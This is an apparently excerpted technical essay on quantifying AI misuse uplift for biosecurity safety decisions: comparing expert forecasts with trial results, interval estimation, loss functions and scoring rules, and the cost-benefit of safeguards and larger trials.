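The survey by Parry and colleagues is a rare case in which experts predicted uplift and a trial then measured it. The table gives each group's median forecast. The last column is the implied risk ratio, calculated here from the medians.

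| | Internet only | With AI | Implied ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.25 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

Parry and colleagues conclude that superforecasters were the most accurate group and virologists the least. That is true of the success rates, but the virologists came closest on the ratio, with 1.3 against the trial's pooled estimate of 1.32 for the core tasks. They greatly overestimated how often novices would succeed, but not how much AI would help. A ratio of two medians can differ from the typical forecaster's own ratio, and the groups were so small that no difference between them was statistically significant. Still, anyone who chooses experts by their record should check that the record is for the quantity they want estimated.

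The forecasters gave quantiles as well as best guesses, and Parry and colleagues used them to score accuracy across 12 questions. But their summary does not report how many of the ranges contained the actual success rates. That share would be the most direct evidence available on whether experts' ranges for uplift are wide enough.

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, having seen the trial's results and one another's forecasts. The median estimate of outbreak risk fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Nine people raised their estimates, 26 lowered them and 30 left them unchanged. The spread between forecasters narrowed substantially, which Parry and colleagues describe as greater consensus. But some of the narrowing was probably conformity. The trial had only nine successes, so it gave forecasters little new evidence, and seeing one another's forecasts can draw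 people towards the group average.

The forecasters also predicted the result of a repeat trial with 2026 models. Their median prediction for the success rate with AI was 7%, and the middle half of the predictions ran from 6% to 7.5%. This narrow range shows only how closely the forecasters' best guesses agree. Even if the true rate were exactly 7%, chance alone could produce a result anywhere from 1% to 13% in an arm of 77 people.

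### An uplift model for a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is below a stated level. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, include a model that converts judgements and test results into yearly harm. It defines uplift as the risk with the AI assistant minus the risk without it. In each situation, the risk is

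risk = a × D × (average probability of success)

Here a is the number of attempts per year and D is the damage from a successful one. The average is over how long attackers are willing to work, because someone who works for six months is more likely to succeed than someone who works for one month. Experts estimate a, D, the distribution of working times and the success curve for attackers without AI. Capability tests inform the success curve for attackers with an unrestricted assistant. Red-teamers measure how long it takes to get harmful requests past the safeguards, and the model adds this time to every attempt.

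In an invented example, attackers make 100 attempts a year, of which 80 last one month and 20 last six months. Without AI, the short attempts always fail and the long ones succeed 1% of the time, which gives 0.2 successes a year. With an unrestricted assistant, the short attempts succeed 0.2% of the time and the long ones 3%, which gives 0.76 successes a year. With safeguards, attackers spend half their time evading them. The short attempts always fail again, and the long ones achieve what three months of work with the unrestricted assistant would, say a 1.2% chance of success, which gives 0.24 successes a year. The safeguards therefore cut the uplift from 0.56 successes a year to 0.04.

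The last figure is a small difference between two similar numbers, so a modest error in one judgement causes a large error in the result. If the 1.2% were really 1.5%, the uplift would be 0.10, two and a half times as much. A single value for uplift from this model therefore means little without a range.

The model also rests on six assumptions. Clymer and colleagues say some of these are false but argue that a developer can make all of them cautious. One is that AI affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes. Another is that the number of attempts is fixed, whereas Murray and colleagues attribute part of the added risk in their scenarios to AI drawing in more attackers or enabling more attempts.

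Clymer and colleagues call this a "toy model" with very uncertain inputs. One remedy is to make cautious choices, but they also warn that overly cautious evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily. The excess caution compounds quickly when it is applied at every step. Suppose a model multiplies five independent inputs, and the 95% upper bound of each is twice its best guess. A developer who uses all five upper bounds gets a result 32 times the best guess. The 95% upper bound of the product is only 4.7 times the best guess, and the chance of exceeding 32 times is about one in 8,500. It is better to carry the full range of every input through the calculation and apply caution only to the final result.

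### Adjusting the trial's range for newer models

An adjustment factor can extend the trial's pooled range to newer models. For a new laboratory task, the bell-curve approximation of the log risk ratio has a mean of 0.331 and a standard deviation of 0.322. The two invented experts supplied an adjustment factor with a 95% range of 0.9 to 2.5. If the logarithm of this factor also follows a bell curve, the factor's median is 1.5, and its logarithm has a mean of 0.405 and a standard deviation of 0.261.

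Multiplying two ratios means adding their logarithms, so the means add up to 0.736. If errors in the trial and in the experts' judgement are unrelated, the squares of the standard deviations add too:

√(0.322² + 0.261²) = 0.414

The 95% range is 0.736 ± 1.96 × 0.414 on the log scale, which converts back to 0.93 to 4.7.

| | Trial | Adjustment for newer models | Trial × adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
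| Basis | Data and a statistical model | Judgement | Both |
| Median | 1.39 | 1.5 | 2.09 |
| 95% range | 0.74 to 2.62 | 0.9 to 2.5 | 0.93 to 4.7 |
| Probability that uplift exceeds 2 | 13% | | 54% |

A developer with a threshold of 2 would probably find the first column mildly reassuring and read the last as a warning. Most of the change comes from where the experts centred the adjustment rather than from their uncertainty about it. If they had centred it on 1 with the same spread, the combined range would be 0.62 to 3.1, and the probability of exceeding 2 would be 19%. Uncertainty about newer models therefore adds 6 percentage points, and the experts' belief that these models are 1.5 times as helpful adds another 35.

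Forecasts give 1.5 some support. The forecasters expected a success rate with AI of 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030, compared with the 5.2% observed in 2025. If the control rate stayed the same, the ratio would rise by a factor of 1.3 in 2026 and 2.1 in 2030. But the 5.2% comes from four successes, and the same forecasters had been far too optimistic about the 2025 models. Parry and colleagues also note that AI has improved faster on benchmarks than most forecasters expected, so it isn't obvious whether to adjust their forecasts up or down.

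Averaging the experts' quantiles instead of their probabilities would have changed the combined range to about 1.02 to 4.3. That range excludes "no effect", which neither the trial nor the first expert had ruled out. The probability of exceeding 2 would hardly have changed, because both methods put the centre in the same place. That probability depends far more on which expert is right. It is 31% with the first expert's adjustment alone and 76% with the second's.

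## Judging an interval with a loss function

The two ways of combining the experts' answers about newer models gave 95% ranges of 0.93 to 4.7 and 1.02 to 4.3. Choosing between them requires deciding how heavily to penalize an interval for being wide and for missing the true value. A loss function sets both penalties by assigning a loss to a reported interval for each possible true value. The analyst then reports the interval with the lowest expected loss under the posterior distribution.

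Casella and Hwang (1991) observe in *Evaluating Confidence Sets Using Loss Functions* that statisticians traditionally judge an interval by its size and its probability of coverage, and that no single well-defined loss function measures both. Someone has to choose a loss function, and one that looks sensible can reward bad reports.

### A charge for width and a reward for being right

The simplest loss charges for width and pays a fixed reward, k, if the interval contains the true value:

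loss = width − k × (1 if the interval contains the true value, 0 if it does not)

Suppose an analyst adds a thin slice of width h to the interval. This increases the penalty for width by h. It also raises the probability of containing the true value by f × h, where f is the posterior density at that point (the probability per unit of width), so the expected reward rises by k × f × h. The slice is worth adding if k × f is greater than 1. The best report therefore includes exactly the values whose posterior density exceeds 1/k.

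The bell-curve approximation for a new laboratory task has a standard deviation of 0.322 on the log scale. With k = 5.52, the cutoff density is 0.18, which the curve reaches 1.96 standard deviations from its centre. The best interval is therefore the 95% range, 0.74 to 2.62.

It is hard to choose a reasonable k. Rice, Lumley and Szpiro (2008), in *Trading Bias for Precision*, point out that k is measured in units of one divided by a probability density, which few people can interpret, and that its meaning changes with the sample size. Owen objects, more seriously, that fixing the exchange rate between width and coverage also fixes the coverage of the best interval, which may differ from the level in the report.

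### Worse data, narrower report

Setting k to 5.52 gives 95% coverage only when the posterior standard deviation is 0.322. The next table shows the intervals for worse data with the same k. Each interval's width is its upper end divided by its lower end.

| Posterior standard deviation (log scale) | Top ÷ bottom, 95% interval | Top ÷ bottom, best interval under this loss | Probability that the best interval contains the truth |
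|---|---|---|---|
| 0.322 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 95% |
| 0.65 | 13 | 7.6 | 88% |
| 1.0 | 50 | 12 | 79% |
| 1.34 | 190 | 14 | 68% |
| 2.0 | 2,500 | 5.8 | 34% |
| Above 2.2 | Over 5,000 | 1 (a single point) | 0% |

As uncertainty grows, the best interval at first widens, but more slowly than the uncertainty does. It starts to narrow once the standard deviation passes about 1.34. Above 2.2, the density is below the cutoff everywhere, so including any slice would add more to the loss than it removes, and a team with almost no information would report a single number.

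The second row matches the Active Site trial's core result, which has a standard error of 0.65. With a flat prior, the 95% interval is 0.22 to 2.83, but the interval that minimizes the expected loss is the 88% interval, 0.29 to 2.18. Its upper end is below the pooled model's 2.62, although the pooled estimate uses far more data. A small trial can reach the last row. In the earlier example with four successes in one arm and none in the other, adding a tenth of a success to each arm gave a ratio of 40. The standard error of its logarithm is about 3.2, so the team would minimize the expected loss by reporting "40" with no range.

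Casella, Hwang and Robert (1993), in *A Paradox in Decision-Theoretic Interval Estimation*, described this behaviour for Student's t interval, the standard interval for an average when the spread of the data is unknown. Owen recounts that the statistician James Berger had told them of a version in which, under this loss, the usual t interval does worse than a rule that gives the same interval unless the data are very noisy, in which case it gives a single point.

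Containing the truth lowers an interval's loss by at most k. With k = 5.52, an interval wider than 5.52 on the log scale has a positive loss even when it contains the truth, while a single point has zero loss. Whenever the usual interval is that wide, giving up and reporting a single point therefore produces a smaller loss. Rice and colleagues report Berger's diagnosis that the loss function limits the reward for containing the truth but not the penalty for width.

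### Two repairs and a refusal

Casella and colleagues fix the loss by replacing the width with an increasing function of the width that levels off. Suppose the reward is 1 and the penalty for a width w is w/(w + 2.29), which never reaches 1. The best interval then contains the truth with 95% probability when the standard deviation is 0.322 or 1.0, and 97% when it is 2.0. This removes the paradox, but the analyst has to justify a penalty function instead of a single number. Rice and colleagues noted in 2008 that statisticians had not generally adopted such losses.

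Kabaila (2012), in *Note on a paradox in decision-theoretic interval estimation*, keeps the linear penalty on width but divides the width by σ, the standard deviation of the individual observations. Each unit of width therefore adds less to the loss when the data are noisier. Because σ is unknown, the calculation averages 1/σ over the posterior distribution of σ, which makes the penalty per unit of width proportional to 1/s, where s is the sample standard deviation. With the standard noninformative prior and a suitable k, the best interval is exactly the usual t interval, however noisy the data are.

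The suitable k depends on the sample size, so an analyst would need a new k for each trial. The method also needs a separate parameter for spread. Yes-or-no outcomes don't have one, because the success rate determines their standard deviation, so the method does not apply directly to an uplift trial that counts successes.

Kabaila does not recommend his repair for wider use. He argues that expected width and coverage are very different criteria and that statisticians should not "shoehorn" them into one number. He would require that coverage never fall below the stated level and then minimise the expected width, averaged over the possible true values.

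That rule can also fail to give a useful interval when the data are least informative. *Revisiting the Lost Submarine Problem* (Almudevar, 2026) describes a rescue crew looking for a hatch at the centre of a sunken submarine after two bubbles have risen from random points along its length. The hatch must be very near the bubbles' midpoint if they are almost a full length apart, but it could be up to half a length away on either side if they are close together.

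Suppose the crew wants 95% coverage with the shortest possible search on average. The best rule searches every possible position unless the bubbles are within about 2.5% of the submarine's length of each other, which happens 5% of the time. In those cases it searches a single point and is practically certain to fail, while in the other 95% it is certain to succeed. Skipping the full search when the bubbles are this close shortens the average search the most, because close bubbles give the least information and leave the most positions to search.

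Almudevar defends this answer as the right one for a crew that wants to minimise its average search. If width matters only when the interval contains the hatch, the best interval has a constant width, except where the bubbles rule out some of the positions in it. He concludes that different purposes call for different intervals, and that having several methods is an advantage. For a safety team, the example shows that 95% coverage over many trials does not guarantee a sensible report from the least informative trial.

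### The interval score

Both paradoxes depend on treating all misses alike. Under the simple loss, an interval of 0.74 to 2.62 receives the same penalty whether the true ratio is 2.7 or 10. Rice and colleagues find this implausible in science, where being closer to the truth is nearly always better. They make an exception for fields such as drug licensing, where the true value stops mattering after a final yes-or-no decision. Capability thresholds also lead to a yes-or-no decision, but the true value still matters afterwards, because a model that multiplies success by 10 does more harm than one that multiplies it by 2.7.

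Robert Winkler's interval score, from 1972, charges for the size of the miss. For an interval from l to u and a true value θ,

score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (l − θ, if θ is below l) + (2/α) × (θ − u, if θ is above u)

Here α is the probability that should fall outside the interval, and lower scores are better. For a 95% interval, α is 0.05 and 2/α is 40, so each unit by which the interval misses the true value adds as much to the score as 40 units of width. On the log scale, the interval of 0.74 to 2.62 has a width of 1.26. The score is 2.5 if the true ratio is 2.7 and about 55 if it is 10.

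Moving the upper end of the interval outward by a small step adds the step's length to the width. If the true value lies beyond the upper end, the step also reduces the penalty by 40 times its length. Moving outward therefore lowers the expected loss as long as the probability above the upper end is greater than 1 in 40, so the best upper end leaves exactly 2.5% above it. By the same argument, the best lower end leaves 2.5% below it, so the best report is the equal-tailed 95% interval. A penalty of 4 would give the 50% interval, 20 the 90% interval and 200 the 99% interval.

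In the next table, three analysts share the same posterior distribution, with a standard deviation of 0.322. One reports the correct interval, one halves its width and one doubles it, all on the log scale.

| Reported interval | Probability that it contains the truth | Width | Expected penalty | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.02 to 1.91 | 67% | 0.63 | 2.23 | 2.9 |
| 0.74 to 2.62 | 95% | 1.26 | 0.24 | 1.5 |
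| 0.39 to 4.92 | 99.99% | 2.52 | 0.00 | 2.5 |

The overconfident report has the highest loss, yet a developer might most like to receive it because it excludes both "no effect" and a doubling. The overcautious report's loss is lower, but still far higher than the correct report's.

The score does not lead to a paradox. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, the best interval always extends 1.96 standard deviations on either side of the mean, and its expected score is proportional to the standard deviation. Worse data therefore produce a wider interval and a worse score.

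The developer can also use the score to see when a choice hardly matters. If averaging the experts' probabilities gives the right distribution for newer models, reporting the narrower range of 1.02 to 4.3 raises the expected score from 1.94 to 1.99. If averaging their quantiles is right, reporting the wider range raises it from 1.72 to 1.76. The developer loses little either way and would do better to work on finding out which expert is right.

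Rice and colleagues derive the same interval from a loss that adds α times the interval's half-width to the distance by which it misses. This loss is the interval score multiplied by α/2, but it makes the trade-off between width and misses easier to discuss. A team that wants a 95% interval is in effect willing to accept an extra unit of half-width to avoid 0.05 units of expected miss.

### Which intervals a score can draw out honestly

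A developer who asks an outside expert for a range wants the expert's real opinion. Statisticians call a type of interval elicitable if some scoring rule gives its best expected score only to people who report that interval truthfully. In *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, Brehmer and Gneiting (2020) work out which types are elicitable.

A scoring rule can elicit an equal-tailed interval because the interval's ends are percentiles, which can be elicited separately. This is a good reason to ask experts who estimate uplift for their 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles. The looser request for "a 95% range" allows many answers, and Brehmer and Gneiting show that no scoring rule gives its best expected score to exactly those answers.

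A loss function can also judge a modal interval, which has a width fixed in advance and is placed where the expert thinks it is most likely to contain the truth. For example, a developer could ask which twofold range is most likely to contain the uplift for a new laboratory task. Under the bell-curve approximation, the answer is 0.98 to 1.97, with a probability of 72%. The scoring rule counts hits and misses, and Brehmer and Gneiting prove that it is essentially the only one that works for this type of interval.

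The shortest interval with 95% probability does not qualify, at least for many realistic collections of distributions. Brehmer and Gneiting show why with an example from earlier work by Rafael Frongillo and Ian Kash. Suppose an expert believes that a quantity has a 95% probability of lying between 0 and 1, spread evenly, and a 5% probability of lying between 2 and 5. This expert's shortest 95% interval is 0 to 1. A second expert spreads the 95% evenly between 0 and 2, so the second expert's shortest interval is 0 to 2.

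Now suppose the first expert gives the second expert's view a 1% chance of being right. The probability between 0 and 1 falls slightly below 95%, and the missing probability is spread thinly between 1 and 2, so the shortest interval jumps to 0 to 2. But expected scores change gradually as opinions change. If a rule gave 0 to 1 a strictly better expected score than 0 to 2 before the doubt, it would still do so after a small enough doubt. The expert would then expect a better score for giving the wrong interval.

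The proof covers collections of distributions that have gaps, like the one between 1 and 2 here. Brehmer and Gneiting leave the question open for distributions with some probability everywhere, including mixtures of bell curves. For a single bell curve, the shortest interval is also the equal-tailed one, so reporting it gives the best expected interval score.

Other rules besides the interval score also reward honest equal-tailed intervals. For example, an analyst can apply an increasing function, such as the logarithm or the square root, to the ends of the interval and to the true value before calculating the score. Brehmer and Gneiting show that, under two conditions, the interval score is the only such rule, apart from changes that cannot affect which report is best.

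One condition is symmetry, which means that flipping the scale leaves the score unchanged. For log ratios, the score should not depend on whether the analyst divides the treatment rate by the control rate or the reverse. The other condition is that the score stays the same when every value shifts by the same amount. On the log scale, such a shift multiplies every ratio by the same factor, as happens when an analyst switches to an older model as the baseline. A smooth score that doubles whenever all the values double would also meet the second condition. Both conditions are reasonable for log risk ratios, so the interval score on the log scale is a good default. Public forecasting projects, including the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, have also widely used versions of the score.

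When experts forecast small counts, their intervals can contain the result more often than the stated level even if they report honestly. Suppose an expert forecasts the number of successes in a small trial and gives probabilities of 10%, 40%, 40% and 10% to 0, 1, 2 and 3 successes. At the 80% level, the intervals 1 to 2, 0 to 2, 1 to 3 and 0 to 3 all have an expected score of 3, so an honest expert could report any of them, although their probabilities of containing the result range from 80% to 100%. A reviewer should therefore not treat excess coverage of small counts as proof of excess caution.

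### Changing from ratios to logarithms

So far the width has been in log-ratio units, but a report might measure it on the ratio scale instead. The table shows the effect on three kinds of 95% interval for a new laboratory task. The third kind, the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations, is also the best report under a loss that Rice and colleagues derive from the squared distance between the truth and the middle of the interval.

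| Interval | Worked out on the log scale | Worked out on the ratio scale |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-tailed | 0.74 to 2.62 | 0.74 to 2.62 |
| Shortest | 0.74 to 2.62 | 0.65 to 2.43 |
| Mean ± 1.96 standard deviations | 0.74 to 2.62 | 0.52 to 2.42 |

Switching from the ratio to its logarithm changes which ratios the shortest interval covers, but not which ones the equal-tailed interval covers. If 2.5% of the probability lies above a ratio of 2.62, then 2.5% lies above the logarithm of 2.62. The shortest interval changes because equal steps in the ratio are not equal steps in its logarithm, so the two scales measure an interval's length differently. The equal-tailed interval would include a threshold of 2.5, but the shortest interval on the ratio scale would not. A developer who reports the shortest interval could therefore get a more reassuring result by changing the scale, without changing the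 data or the model.

The scores depend on the scale, even though the best report does not. Suppose one forecaster gives 0.5 to 2, another gives 1 to 3, and the true ratio is 1.5. Both intervals contain the true ratio, so the narrower one scores better. The first is narrower on the ratio scale (widths of 1.5 and 2), but the second is narrower on the log scale (widths of 1.39 and 1.10). An organiser who wants to rank forecasters should choose the scale before seeing any results.

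When the control arm has no successes, both scales may fail. In the example with four successes against none, the interval for the ratio ran from 1.05 to infinity, so its score is infinite whatever the true ratio is. The interval for the risk difference, −0.6 to 12.6 percentage points, has a finite score.

### When one kind of miss costs more

The interval score charges the same for uplift above the upper end as for uplift below the lower end. In a misuse evaluation, uplift above the range is usually the more serious error. Nothing in the derivation requires equal penalties, so an analyst can set one penalty, A, for each unit by which the truth exceeds the upper end and another, B, for each unit by which it falls short of the lower end:

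loss = (u − l) + B × (l − θ, if θ is below l) + A × (θ − u, if θ is above u)

The same small-step argument applies to each end separately. Moving the upper end outward is worthwhile as long as the probability above it exceeds 1/A, and moving the lower end outward is worthwhile as long as the probability below it exceeds 1/B.

If A is 100 and B is 10, the best interval to report leaves a 1% probability above it and 10% below, so it runs from the 10th percentile to the 99th. For a new laboratory task, that is 0.92 to 2.95. This interval has an 89% probability of containing the true ratio. It is narrower on the log scale than the equal-tailed 95% interval, even though its upper end is higher, because its lower end, which matters less, is at the 10th percentile instead of the 2.5th.

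The two penalties determine the coverage, so nobody has to choose it separately. The penalties should reflect how serious it is for a developer to add unnecessary safeguards or leave out necessary ones.

A reader needs to know both percentiles. Swapping the penalties gives the 1st to 90th percentiles (0.66 to 2.10), and that interval also has an 89% probability of containing the truth. A report could accurately call either one "an 89% interval", but the upper end given to the developer would be 2.95 or 2.10 depending on whose penalties the analyst had used.

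For an upper bound alone, the analyst sets a penalty of 1 for each unit that the bound rises and 20 for each unit by which the truth exceeds it. The expected penalty is lowest when the truth has a 1/20, or 5%, probability of exceeding the bound, which gives the 95% upper bound of about 2.4.

### Nobody observes the true uplift

Calculating the interval score requires the true value, which an analyst who estimates uplift from a trial never learns. Owen stresses that confidence intervals differ from predictions in this way, since a forecast of a trial's result can be compared with the result. The score therefore applies directly to forecasts of trial results, and to simulations in which the analyst sets the true value.

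Suppose a team wants to forecast the result of its trial of a new laboratory task, with about 60 people per arm and a standard error of 0.335 for the log ratio. Combining this standard error with the uncertainty about the true ratio gives a 95% prediction interval of 0.56 to 3.46, with an expected score of 2.2. The credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62, which describes only the true ratio, would have a worse expected score of 2.8 and would contain the new estimate only 83% of the time.

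A single result is also very weak evidence of who forecasts well. With the Active Site trial's standard error included, the sceptical prior would have given a predicted range of 0.23 to 4.3 for the trial's result, and the optimistic prior a range of 0.53 to 9.6. Both ranges contain the actual ratio of 0.79 and have the same width on the log scale, so they get identical scores. Showing which prior forecasts better would take several trials or a much larger one.

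In a simulation, the analyst knows the true value and can score a method over all possible data. Owen describes work by Hofer and Held, who scored intervals for a single success rate this way. The Wald interval did badly, while the Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior did best for rates not close to 0 or 1. The Wilson interval also beats the Wald interval at a true rate of 5%, which is close to the rates in the Active Site trial. With 77 people in an arm, the Wald interval is narrower on average than the Wilson interval (9.3 points against 10.2) but has a worse expected score (17.0 points against 11.7).

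But for confidence intervals, a method that misses its stated coverage can get the best score. Owen simulated 10,000 datasets, each with ten observations from a skewed distribution whose true mean was 1, and compared eleven methods with a stated coverage of 95%. The best (lowest) interval score, 1.90, went to a method whose intervals contained the true mean only 89% of the time. When its intervals missed, they missed by only about 0.16 on average. A method with 94% coverage scored 1.98 because its intervals were about a third longer.

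This does not contradict the proof that honest reports score best. The proof assumes a person who has a probability distribution for the unknown value and reports its percentiles, and a confidence procedure has no such distribution. Owen assumes that no scoring rule can draw out honest confidence intervals. He considers scoring 95% intervals with the harsher penalties of the 99% level, which gives the method with 94% coverage a loss of 3.40, against 4.58 for the method with 89%. But a method with 96% coverage and much longer intervals then ties with the 94% method, so this patch also rewards coverage beyond the intended 95%.

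For an uplift report, it is therefore safer to check a confidence interval's coverage and width separately in simulations, and to use the interval score for forecasts and credible intervals.

### What readers reward

A loss function describes how people ought to value an interval, which may differ from how they actually value it. In their 1995 research on the graininess of judgements, Yaniv and Foster ran three studies in which participants ranked estimates by preference. One question asked for the number of United Nations member countries in 1987. Participants saw the estimates "140 to 150" and "50 to 300", learned that the correct answer was 159, and said which estimate was better. About 90% chose 140 to 150, although only the wider interval contained the correct answer.

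The participants preferred the narrow estimate, but the wide one has the better (lower) interval score at the 95% level, 250 against 10 + 40 × 9 = 370. At the 80% level, where the penalty is 10 per unit, the narrow estimate scores better, with 100 against 250. The ranking changes at a level of about 92.5%. The participants' choice was therefore not irrational, but it fits a lower level of confidence than safety reports usually claim.

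Yaniv and Foster explain such choices as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. They measure accuracy as the error divided by the interval's width, which makes "130 to 132" a much worse estimate of 159 than "120 to 140". The two errors are similar in size, but the first is 14 times the interval's width and the second is about 1.5 times. Readers forgive a miss more easily when the estimate was less precise.

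People who produce estimates seem to respond to the same preference. Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, asked 43 people for 95% intervals on 42 general-knowledge questions, and the intervals contained the correct answer 43% of the time. The typical participant would have had to widen every interval 17-fold to reach 95%. The intervals were not significantly wider than those of another group, who were free to choose a level of precision they felt comfortable with. The widths were still informative, because people gave wider intervals on questions where they made larger errors.

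These were trivia questions, and biosecurity specialists may do better on their own subject. But the incentives that Yaniv and Foster describe are stronger in uplift research. Readers can credit an expert for precision immediately, but for accuracy only once the true answer is known. That happens quickly for a general-knowledge question but never for uplift, so an expert whose ranges are too narrow will lose credit only if someone also asks for forecasts of trial results and scores them.

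## Setting coverage and width for a safety decision

A developer that has a range for uplift still has to decide whether to add safeguards. If the whole range lies below the threshold, the evaluation has ruled out that uplift exceeds it. If the whole range lies above the threshold, the evaluation has established that uplift exceeds it. If the range includes the threshold, the developer has to decide without knowing whether uplift exceeds it.

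The analyst's choice of coverage can decide the verdict. For a new laboratory task, the bell-curve approximation of Active Site's pooled result gives a 70% interval of 1.00 to 1.94 and a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the threshold is 2, the 70% interval lies below it, but the 95% interval includes it. The verdict changes at about 74% coverage, although the probability of exceeding 2 is about 13% whichever interval is reported.

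Fixing the coverage level before the trial stops anyone from choosing one afterwards to get the verdict they want. It doesn't justify choosing 95%, which is a convention unrelated to biosecurity.

### The cost of each mistake

The developer can make two mistakes. A false alarm means adding safeguards to a model that is below the threshold, which costs engineering time and blocks legitimate users. A miss means releasing a model above the threshold without them. Let p be the probability that uplift exceeds the threshold, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Adding safeguards has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and leaving them out has an expected cost of p × M. Safeguards are the cheaper choice when

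p × M > (1 − p) × F, or equivalently p > F / (F + M).

If a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1/11, or 9%, so a 13% probability is enough to justify safeguards. If a miss is only 5 times as bad, the cut-off is 1/6, or 17%, and the developer can go without safeguards. At a 13% probability, the two choices are equally good when a miss is about 6.7 times as bad as a false alarm.

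An equal-tailed 95% interval leaves 2.5% of the probability above its upper end. Under the rule, a developer who drops safeguards only when that end is below the threshold of 2 is therefore acting as if a miss were 39 times as bad as a false alarm.

| Equal-tailed interval | Upper end | Verdict against 2 | Implied cost of a miss ÷ false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.73 | Ruled out | 3 |
| 70% | 1.94 | Ruled out | 5.7 |
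| 80% | 2.10 | Undecided | 9 |
| 90% | 2.37 | Undecided | 19 |
| 95% | 2.62 | Undecided | 39 |
| 99% | 3.19 | Undecided | 199 |

A developer who prefers bounds to probabilities can apply the same rule by comparing the threshold with the upper bound that matches their cost ratio. For a cost ratio of 10, that is the 91% upper bound, which is 2.14 here.

The cost ratio is very hard to estimate. When told to assume a fivefold uplift, Parry and colleagues' forecasters raised their median probability of a catastrophic outbreak by 0.4 percentage points. If a miss added that much to the yearly chance of a $1 trillion outbreak, it would cost $4 billion a year on average. If unnecessary safeguards cost $100 million a year, the ratio would be 40 and the cut-off 2.4%. But the middle half of the same forecasters' baseline estimates spanned a factor of 200. If the added risk were 200 times smaller, the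 ratio would be 0.2 and the cut-off 83%.

The rule won't settle an argument between people who disagree that much about the danger, but it does show what they disagree about. Sometimes the disagreement doesn't affect the decision. For example, after the invented experts adjusted for newer models, the probability of exceeding 2 was 54%. At that probability, safeguards are the better choice as long as a false alarm is no worse than a miss.

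### What a range adds to a probability

Although the cost rule needs only p, a report should also give the interval, because readers may have different thresholds and costs. A regulator may put the cost ratio at 30 and a biotechnology company at 3, and either may care about a different level of uplift. Using the same approximation, a reader can calculate from the interval of 0.74 to 2.62 that the probability of exceeding 1.5 is 41% and of exceeding 2.5 is 3.5%. With a cost ratio of 10, that reader would want safeguards if the threshold were 1.5 or 2, but not if it were 2.5.

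The interval also shows how far uplift might exceed a threshold of 2. Suppose a different evaluation has a median of 1.9 and a 95% interval of 1.74 to 2.08. The probability that uplift exceeds 2 is again 13%, but if it does, it averages about 2.05 in this evaluation and about 2.4 in the one with the wider interval.

The cost rule treats these two cases alike because it assigns the same penalty to every miss. This is a weakness, since attackers gain almost nothing extra from an uplift of 2.05 compared with 1.95. A developer who can say how harm grows with uplift should compare the expected harm directly with the cost of safeguards, which requires the whole distribution. Few developers could do this today, but publishing a range at least lets others attempt the calculation.

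### The price of more coverage

A 99% interval extends 2.58 standard errors on each side of the estimate, compared with 1.96 for a 95% interval, so it is 31% wider. Because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of participants, keeping the original width takes 1.7 times as many participants. Halving the width at the same coverage takes four times as many.

At the Active Site trial's cost per participant, a 500-person trial would cost $6.2 million. Raising the coverage from 95% to 99% at the same width would increase the cost to about $10.7 million, and halving the width at 95% coverage would increase it to about $25 million.

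When a developer needs to decide whether uplift is below a threshold, a higher coverage level requires more participants. In the earlier hypothetical evaluation, 28% of people succeed with the model and 20% without it, so the estimated uplift is 1.4. Putting the upper end of the interval just below a threshold of 2 would take about 56 people per arm for a 70% interval, 200 for a 95% interval and 340 for a 99% interval. These figures assume that the estimate comes out at exactly 1.4. If 1.4 is the true uplift and the developer wants a 90% chance that the upper end of the 95% interval falls below 2, it needs about 540 people per arm.

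Adding participants reduces only sampling error, so a developer whose range is wide for other reasons would do better to test more tasks or newer models.

### When a larger trial is worth the wait

A trial is worth running only if its result could change the decision. Its value of information is the expected reduction in losses from wrong decisions.

Suppose again that a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, and let a false alarm be a loss of 1. If the probability that uplift exceeds 2 is 13%, adding safeguards has an expected loss of 0.87 and leaving them out has an expected loss of 1.30, so the developer adds them. If the developer knew the true uplift, it would make no mistakes, so no trial can reduce the expected loss by more than 0.87.

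A real trial is worth less because its result can still be misleading. To value one, the analyst updates the distribution for each result it might produce, picks the action with the lower expected loss, and averages those losses across the results. With 250 people per arm, the developer would have a 1.7% chance of a miss and a 31% chance of a false alarm. The expected loss is 10 × 0.017 + 0.31, or about 0.48, which is 0.39 less than if the developer decided now.

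The next table repeats the calculation for other sizes, assuming that the new trial tests the task the distribution describes and that about 6% of people in each arm succeed.

| People per arm | Cost of the trial | Value, in false alarms | Worth running if a false alarm costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77 | $1.9 million | 0.20 | $10 million |
| 250 | $6.2 million | 0.39 | $16 million |
| 690 | $17 million | 0.56 | $30 million |

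Bigger trials have diminishing returns. If a false alarm costs $50 million, the middle trial is worth the most after subtracting its own cost, at about $13.5 million, compared with about $8 million for the smallest and about $11 million for the largest.

Delay reduces all of these values. Suppose the developer keeps safeguards on during the trial, the trial takes eight months, and the model stays in use for a year. The developer can then use the result to avoid only the last four months of unnecessary safeguards. The trial with 250 people per arm would pay for itself only if a year of unnecessary safeguards cost more than about $47 million. If the developer instead released the model without safeguards while waiting for the result, users would have eight months of unprotected access.

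In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, a researcher who runs such studies makes the related complaint that safety decisions usually depend on how well people will use a model over the years after its launch, while trials measure how well they use it now. Paskov and colleagues also report that researchers can't rerun a human trial on a new model as they would a benchmark, because they have to recruit new people. A trial may therefore be more valuable for what researchers learn about the next few models than for what they learn about the model they tested. The calculation above doesn't include that benefit.

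### Choosing without a single prior

The cost rule uses a single probability, but the probability of a doubling, given the nine successes in the Active Site trial, was 1% under the sceptical prior and 35% under the optimistic one. With a cut-off of 9%, the rule would call for safeguards only under the optimistic prior.

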